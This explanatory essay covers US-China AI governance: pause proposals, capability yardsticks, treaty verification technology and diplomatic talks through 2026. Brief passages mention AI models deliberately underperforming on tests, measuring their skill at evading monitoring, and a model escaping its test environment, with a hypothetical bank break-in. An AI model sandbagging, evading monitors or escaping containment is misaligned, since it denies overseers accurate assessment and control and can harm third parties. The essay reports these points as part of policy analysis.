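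A one-month pause would use up only a small part of the American lead. It would also reassure rivals who might otherwise steal the technology or attack. MacAskill accepts that the plan would fail if the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, though he considers that very unlikely. He also accepts that the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

A month is very little time to write so many treaties. MacAskill compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, but the 1945 conference in San Francisco took two months and began with a draft from the great powers. His plan would need most of the text to be ready beforehand. A commenter on the note for Forethought warns that experts might declare an intelligence explosion too early, or that everyone might wait for one that never comes while the dangers of gradual progress build up. The convention is best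 understood as a supplement to an earlier treaty, and MacAskill presents it as unfinished work that he doesn't plan to take further.

### Slowing down together, or building together

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own proposal, *AI 2040*, a scenario that its forecasters recommend but do not predict. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters call the scenario "Plan A", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecasters think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. Plan A has a target date, whereas MIRI would wait for as long as the work takes.

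A planned end makes it easier to win support for a pause and gives companies something to look forward to. But if researchers had not solved alignment by 2040, a government that had already waited ten years would find it hard to ask for ten more. The same forecasters have also moved their predicted dates earlier since July, so governments may have much less time to act than Plan A allowed.

A joint laboratory would replace the race with a shared project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member countries would ban such work elsewhere and share the benefits. A US-China laboratory could work the same way. In the models of the race, sharing the prize makes both sides more careful, and two countries that own the same AI have little to fear from each other's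 success.

A joint laboratory would face severe practical obstacles. Scientists from each country would learn what the other's scientists know, and either government might copy the models and leave. Since 2011, American law has prevented NASA from working directly with China without special clearance, and advanced AI is more sensitive than most space science. The laboratory would also still have to solve alignment. MIRI objects that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align a superintelligence, and it mentions a globally monitored project only as something that might come at the end of its ban. MacAskill's convention could also hand further development to an international collaboration.

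A laboratory that worked only on safety would be easier to agree on, but it would not limit anything. The other proposals differ most in when they start to restrict developers and how they stop:

| Proposal | What it restricts | When the limits apply | Who must join | How they end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | As soon as the treaty takes effect | The US and China, then nearly every country | When both agree that it is safe to continue |
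| Conditional treaty | Projects that fail an audit | When auditors find an unacceptable risk | Countries with frontier developers | When the risk is acceptable again |
| Plan A | Frontier AI research | Before superintelligence is close | The US and China at least | With superintelligence in 2040 |
| MacAskill's convention | Frontier development | When experts declare an intelligence explosion | The US; others may join by pausing | After a month, unless governments extend it |
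| Joint laboratory | Frontier development outside the laboratory | When the laboratory opens | The US and China at least | No agreed end |

### Choosing a yardstick

MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do. It proposes limiting training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while a developer can calculate the compute in advance.

Limits on compute can miss some kinds of progress. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and earns rewards. They can then make it more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the size of pretraining would miss gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. MIRI's limit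 covers both stages of training, but not the compute a model uses to answer.

Tests of a model's abilities are a closer measure of the danger. But they can only be run after at least some of the training, a model may deliberately do badly on them, and the US and China would argue about which ones to use. Moonshot's choice of 35 tests for Kimi K3 shows how much they could disagree about.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a third yardstick (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while one that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called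 loss, which is also lower for better models.

Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms as well as increases in compute. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who considers it a much better measure than compute alone for this reason. Perplexity also improves fairly predictably during pretraining, so a developer could predict when a model would reach a limit and stop training before then.

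On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built a broader proposal on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. A treaty would also have to settle where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal lacks all three.

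Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he did not think loss was enough for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

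Kaplan also argues that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give a model unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests related measures, including how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its actions.

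The most serious objection to a treaty limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is that cheating would be easy. Companies that want to cooperate could probably agree on how to measure perplexity, but two rival governments would have to agree on a secret test text, probably in several languages, and then trust that nobody had made a strong model look weak. Cheating on a compute limit requires chips, which inspectors might find. A treaty would do better to use compute as the firm limit and treat test results and perplexity as warnings that the limit is too high.

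A common ceiling can also stop the leading country first. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling at the present American frontier, American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue for about eight months. A ceiling below both countries' best models, like MIRI's, would stop them at the same time.

### Would a pause freeze the ranking?

China could complain that a pause would keep it permanently behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed the United States or Britain. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An AI treaty that formally allowed China less compute than the United States would invite the same resentment.

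MIRI's draft sets the same training limit for everyone. American companies would keep their better models and larger stock of chips, but they could no longer use those chips to widen their lead. The ranking would change little over a few years but might change a lot over ten or 20, because the countries would still compete in chips, electricity and robots, and China is already ahead in the last two. The council could limit chip production, but only with China's consent. Americans therefore have more reason to object to a long pause than to a short one, unless the treaty covers chip factories from the start.

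### What a delay would cost

Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and a pause would delay those benefits. Kokotajlo, whose group wrote Plan A, told Semafor that his team were "not exactly de-growthers" but that people had to avoid the risks if they wanted the benefits. MIRI adds that existing models and specialised ones would remain available.

A delay could still lead to an enormous number of deaths. More than 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in over 300 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about four percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. The number of deaths that superintelligence could prevent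 is a guess, but the calculation shows that even if the danger is 10%, supporters of a pause have to establish that the delay itself would remove a good part of it. That depends on researchers making progress in the meantime and on nobody else building superintelligence first.

### Countries that stay outside

MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. That would be useful but not long enough for MIRI's purposes, so it drafted its treaty to include nearly every country.

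The treaty's main incentive for joining is access to chips, which members could buy and the coalition would normally refuse to sell to anyone else. A country would struggle to replace them on its own, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and only ASML makes the machines that print them. Taiwan could not easily sign the treaty, because China claims it as its territory. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections without being a member.

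Controlling chips would work fairly well while AI development needs thousands of scarce chips, but poorly if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems on ordinary computers. A country outside the treaty could also start with today's open-weight models. MIRI's proposed research ban and threats against countries that don't join are meant to cover those cases, so the treaty would depend most on its harshest provisions once chips were no longer scarce.

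### Parallel steps without a treaty

Even if Sheehan is right that a binding agreement is out of reach for now, each government can act alone. Congress could pass one of the December bills and let the government block dangerous models. China could add tests for loss of control to the political and social tests that its companies already run. Companies can let the other side see some of this. Anthropic, for example, plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor its work and report incidents.

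Nuclear history has an encouraging example. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts, all without a treaty or inspections. But the United States had less use for these weapons now that the Soviet bloc had collapsed, and both governments feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons as it broke up.

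An earlier pause in nuclear testing was less successful. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

Parallel steps work best for precautions that a country wants whatever its rival does, such as protecting models from theft or checking whether they can help terrorists make a biological weapon. They are much less suitable for a cap on training, because the leading country would lose its advantage if the other quietly kept going. Each country could still write the same compute threshold into its own law and require developers to report any training run above it. This would give the two governments a common unit and a list of projects to start from if they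 later negotiated a limit, though the reporting itself would not slow development.

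## How compliance could be checked

The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then secretly made more of them. The ban, called the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972 and has never had inspectors. From about that year Moscow greatly expanded its programme, which employed around 60,000 people, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, counts 40 to 50 research and production sites. Western governments grew suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Moscow blamed tainted meat. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

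A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles worked much better. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let inspectors count them, watch their destruction and visit sites at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray what came out. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the US government says that Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade.

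Inspections gave each government evidence to show its own sceptics, though they were not the only difference between the two cases. By 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to cut the cost of the arms race.

AI is harder to inspect than missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and that no comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. But inspectors can check the chips, buildings and electricity used for AI, because these are physical.

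### What inspectors would need to know

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions:

- Does any country have a large stock of chips that it has not declared?
- Are the declared data centres doing undeclared work?
- Did each declared training run happen as the developer described it?
- Does the run, as described, obey the rules?

A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. Perfect monitoring of 50 data centres achieves little if the banned training run takes place in an undeclared 51st.

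### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some of it. In Case A of the earlier example, a country gets 0.90 if it hurries while its rival is careful, 0.686 if both are careful and 0.56 if both hurry. If inspectors catch cheating with probability q, and the rival then hurries too, cheating is worth 0.90(1 − q) + 0.56q, which is less than 0.686 once q exceeds about 63%. In Case B, a country gains nothing by cheating on a careful rival, even without inspections.

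The 63% depends on the size of the prize and on how much of its head start a cheat keeps after inspectors catch it:

| Assumption | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Case A as it stands | 63% |
| Arriving first is worth 1.5 instead of 1 | 84% |
| A caught cheat expects a prize of 0.8 instead of 0.7 | 82% |
| A caught cheat expects a prize of 0.86 or more | No chance is high enough |

The last two rows show what happens when a country is close to building AGI. If inspectors catch a violation three years before the country could build AGI, it has gained little, but if they catch it three weeks before, the country may still win the race. Inspectors also have less time to catch a violation if the country can build AGI quickly. With an 8% chance of noticing it in any month, they have a 63% chance of noticing it within a year, but only 39% within six months and 22% within three.

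*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses different payoffs, in which a race is much worse than mutual restraint, and finds that a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time. Governments that fear a single breakout more than they value the agreement would want a much higher chance of detection.

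Gan mainly argues that inspection gets harder during a pause. Countries keep adding chips even if they stop developing better models, so a country that cheats later can move faster. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These payoffs are as invented as those in Case A, but the underlying problem is real, and it is a good reason for a long pause, such as the five years in Plan A, to limit chip production as well.

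### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. Each could in principle be used to answer all four questions, and a cheat would have to get past every layer in use. If two independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a cheat, together they would have a 64% chance, just enough for Case A.

Security features inside AI chips would give inspectors the most information. A chip can be built to run only approved system software and to sign a record of the code and data it used. Other features let an inspector test a model without seeing it. Several chip designers already offer versions of this technology, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial with Anthropic. But lone researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' chips, and a government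 would have far more resources. The United States and China would also have to trust chips designed in each other's country. If existing chips turned out to be too insecure, countries might have to replace millions of them. At $30,000 each, four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Network taps are separate devices that record samples of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare these samples with the traffic the declared work should produce. Taps can be added to existing data centres. However, they can't read encrypted traffic without the key, and the simplest ones would miss data that never leaves a server. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips to capture all the data.

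Analogue sensors measure physical signals, such as how much power the chips draw. Inspectors would use these signals to estimate how much work the chips had done and check whether the declared work accounted for it. They would also re-run randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on machines they trusted, to see whether the results matched. If 5% of the parts were false, re-running 50 would have a 92% chance of including a false one. A clever developer might still fake results it had never computed, and researchers have not fully solved that problem. The sensor-based estimates are also imprecise, so small violations could fall within the margin of error. Greater precision might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

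The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a safe way to report violations, ideally through regular in-person meetings with inspectors, so that a government couldn't easily silence them. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could keep spying on the other side. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, but other countries can't easily check a spy's evidence.

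These three layers need little preparation, and a large AI project has many possible sources. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Even so, the Soviet programme had tens of thousands of employees and ran for about 17 years before a senior insider exposed it. A treaty could give scientists a protected way to contact foreign inspectors, which Soviet scientists lacked. But a government determined to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them closely, and it may need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research.

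Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. Funders have spent little on that research. Work on tamper-proof devices that would monitor or restrict chips, one of the main lines of research, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Even the higher total is about 0.005% of a year's private investment in American AI.

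### What the 2026 tests found

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) showed that a power sensor can identify what a single chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Using only the current, their software could tell with 97% accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something else, even for models it had not encountered before.

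They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing each against software that had learned only from the other three. The software caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so even a successful one would give the other country more time to notice.

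*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach on the same type of chip. The software was trained only on recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else, so nobody had to anticipate how hidden training might be disguised. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds. However, if the operator corrupts the initial recording of permitted work, the software can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise that recording closely.

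Kimpson's monitor uses sensors to detect whether a chip is training a model. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these, because a large training run would set off thousands of alarms at once, but nobody has yet shown that they could reliably spot such a run in a full data centre whose operator is trying to deceive them. Inspectors would also need physical access to use the sensors, which can't identify the model being trained or show whether the treaty allows it.

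Network taps are less developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would record a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. An inspector could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have it checked in a secure facility. The design does not need a processor trusted by both the United States and China, which is probably the hardest component for them to agree on. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months.

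### Simpler methods from MIRI

Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, show that inspectors could do a lot without new technology. Countries would register their AI chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. The nuclear treaties again provide a model. Under the 1991 START treaty, inspectors continuously watched the gates of certain missile plants.

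Another proposal is to prevent large training runs by limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions only need to send and receive text. A data centre could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not easily combine for a large training run. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and network equipment, not any code. The slow connections would make it hard to offer images and video, and the method could fail if developers found ways to train models with much less communication.

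Scher and Thiergart also suggest using AI for inspections. An AI system that both countries trusted could examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules. The two governments could also require their models to refuse to help anyone violate the agreement, which would be valuable if AI did most of the research. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. For much more capable systems, it may be as hard as alignment, so a country worried about losing control of its AI should not rely on that AI to enforce the treaty.

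Their estimates of how long each method would take to prepare, made in late 2024, suggest that a treaty signed soon would have to begin with people and cameras:

| Method | Preparation time |
|---|---|
| Chip registers, inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Less than a year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre gates | Less than two years |
| AI systems that inspect secret code | One to four years |
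| Tamper-proof monitoring devices added to existing chips | Two to three years |
| Chips that report their location | Two to four years |
| New AI chips with secure monitoring built in | Three to five years |

### Hidden chips and strict limits

These methods work better on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 or more H100s by its cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. They do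 not rule out a government deliberately hiding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

New chips are much easier to track than existing ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. The number of unregistered chips grows every month that governments delay registration.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's compute limit. The table compares MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with a limit of 10²⁶, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2025, using MIRI's assumptions about the speed of an H100.

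| What escapes the inspectors | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 128 chips with slow outside connections | 3 months | 26 years |
| 5% of the work in a declared data centre with 10,000 chips | 24 days | 6.6 years |
| A hidden site with 1,000 chips | 12 days | 3.3 years |
| A hidden site with 10,000 chips | 1.2 days | 4 months |

A strict limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but much harder to check. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a 5% error in one data centre's accounts could hide a banned training run every month, and even Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips would be too big. With a limit of 10²⁶, inspectors could overlook quite a lot of computing without missing a violation. Several small hidden sites could also work together over the internet, though slow connections would make this less efficient.

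Better algorithms will gradually turn the second problem into the first. At the rate of progress described earlier, in about four years the times in the middle column would apply to models that now take 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty with a loose limit would be easy to check at first, but within a few years it would need either much better inspections or a ban on some research.

A research ban would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody knows how to find every group of eight such chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so testing an idea properly takes more chips.

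Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban, including AI systems that review developers' code and inspectors who work full-time inside the companies, as American regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Informants could also receive rewards, as they do under an American programme for financial crime that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. That would slow progress a great deal, but the remaining effort would include a secret government project, which AI researchers could make far more productive than its size suggests.

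### Why an honest country might refuse

A government that is complying with a treaty may still have good reasons to refuse inspections. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

Inspectors might steal a company's most valuable secrets by copying the training methods and model weights they came to check. To limit this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest doing the most sensitive tests in a shared facility. The inspecting country would supply and run the computers, while the host would control what left the building and allow out little more than a pass or a fail. This should make theft much harder, but someone would have to build the facility, and both countries' security services would have to approve it.

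Military computing is especially sensitive. If a treaty exempted military data centres, any government that wanted to cheat would do so in one. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from secret military sites, so that inspectors can enter the data centres without learning about the military sites. Governments that already have AI data centres at such sites would have to move the chips or let the inspectors in.

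A list of a country's data centres would also show rivals what to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. But their submarine missiles could survive an attack on those bases, whereas most of a country's AI chips may be in a few dozen large buildings. Governments that expect rivals to sabotage their AI projects would be especially reluctant to publish the addresses.

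Inspections can also expose weakness. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons by the time it stopped cooperating with United Nations inspectors in 1998. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was than about how the United States would react. China might not want the United States to learn how few advanced chips it has, how well its domestic chips work, or how many American chips it has obtained despite the export controls. The United States could use any of that information to tighten those controls.

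The United States has refused inspections that it expected to pass. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would endanger military and commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheats. American drug companies had much the same worries about inspectors as AI companies would have now.

Refusing an inspection is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but a treaty can't excuse it, because cheats would refuse too. Nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. In Iraq, that inference helped start a war over weapons that did not exist. Governments can also be too cautious about making accusations. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but that no member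 has ever demanded one.

Baker and colleagues suggest several steps between ignoring a suspicion and abandoning the treaty, such as asking for an explanation, inspecting one site more closely or temporarily shutting down the chips in question. Less revealing inspections would also help. A country that had only to prove how many chips it had, or to pass a test that kept its code secret, would have fewer innocent reasons to refuse, so its rival could take a refusal more seriously.

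## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China promised to keep talking about AI, to tell each other about serious AI incidents and, at least by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. These are political promises with no legal force, and the two governments describe some of them differently. The two countries have not agreed to any inspections of AI, or to any limits that inspectors could check.

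### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a summit in California. The American team raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese team complained about American restrictions on technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table" and finds no substantive agreement in the public record. The two governments later agreed to a second round but did not hold it while Biden was president.

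Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, which makes it their clearest joint position on AI. But it covers only the final decision. Either country could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise its leader on how to respond, and neither can inspect the other's command system. The promise also required little change, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

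Official talks then stopped. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). As announced, the agreement did not commit either government to act on the results.

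A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said more specifically that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). That is an easier subject than the rivalry itself, because neither government wants such groups to have these tools. By September the idea seems to have shrunk to a general promise. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (PTI, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

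American specialists were divided on whether the talks were worth having. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Former officials interviewed for Chow's (2026) *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* said talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses. That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but because the argument is public, it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

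### Washington, September 2026

The AI dialogue began within the trade talks. Shortly before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September, officials discussed AI during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent, who runs the trade talks for the United States, therefore took charge of AI as well. He has Trump's confidence and already knows his Chinese counterparts. But his department has little expertise in AI safety, and negotiators who are also discussing tariffs and soybeans may exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

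After the visit each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
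| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept calling it AI, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Otherwise the two accounts nearly match. The American name may cause trouble later, because a treaty to prevent superintelligence in the usual sense would need a word for it, and the US government now uses that word for ordinary chatbots.

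These texts oblige the two countries to exchange views and open a channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the summit the United States proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. A rule that narrow would leave out many smaller failures of control, which might be the most useful to learn from.

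### What the incident channel would need

Suppose an American company's model escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. A quick call explaining that the model had escaped could correct the mistake. But an American agency that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so Washington would have to back up its account with technical records, which could reveal how the model works and how the company protects it.

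Officials would therefore have to decide in advance what they would share. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but took until 1971 to agree on some of the messages they had to send. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and of any unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems that created such a risk.

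The AI channel also works only if both governments answer it. In August 2022, China cancelled several kinds of military talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary. If Beijing treats the AI channel the same way, the channel could fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for. The two governments could reduce that risk by having technical staff run the channel and speak every week about minor problems, so that a call would not look like a political concession.

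### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, before the leaders' third meeting of the year, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. The exchange on testing is probably the most useful thing either government has proposed so far, because it would give leaders some of the information that Sheehan says they need to stop assuming the worst.

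Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, while both were there for a summit of Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Three different accounts emerged of what they said about AI.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) gives the Chinese government's account of the meeting. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own view and mentions no agreement on it.

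Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI. He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headlines about a deal on guardrails are therefore based on one remark in a television interview. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

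Bessent went furthest, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Beijing does not appear to have confirmed this, and its account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. The Chinese government might well accept the principle, given what Xi said about human control.

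Bessent's two phrases also mean different things. If people must be involved in any military decision, warships could no longer let their guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, as some do now because humans react too slowly. If the rule covers only major actions, a general could order an attack and let a swarm of drones choose its own targets. "Involved" is vague as well, since an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day on a computer's advice is involved in every decision. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

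Both governments agreed to the Lima statement, but only one supports Bessent's version, which covers far more. Neither would slow AI development.

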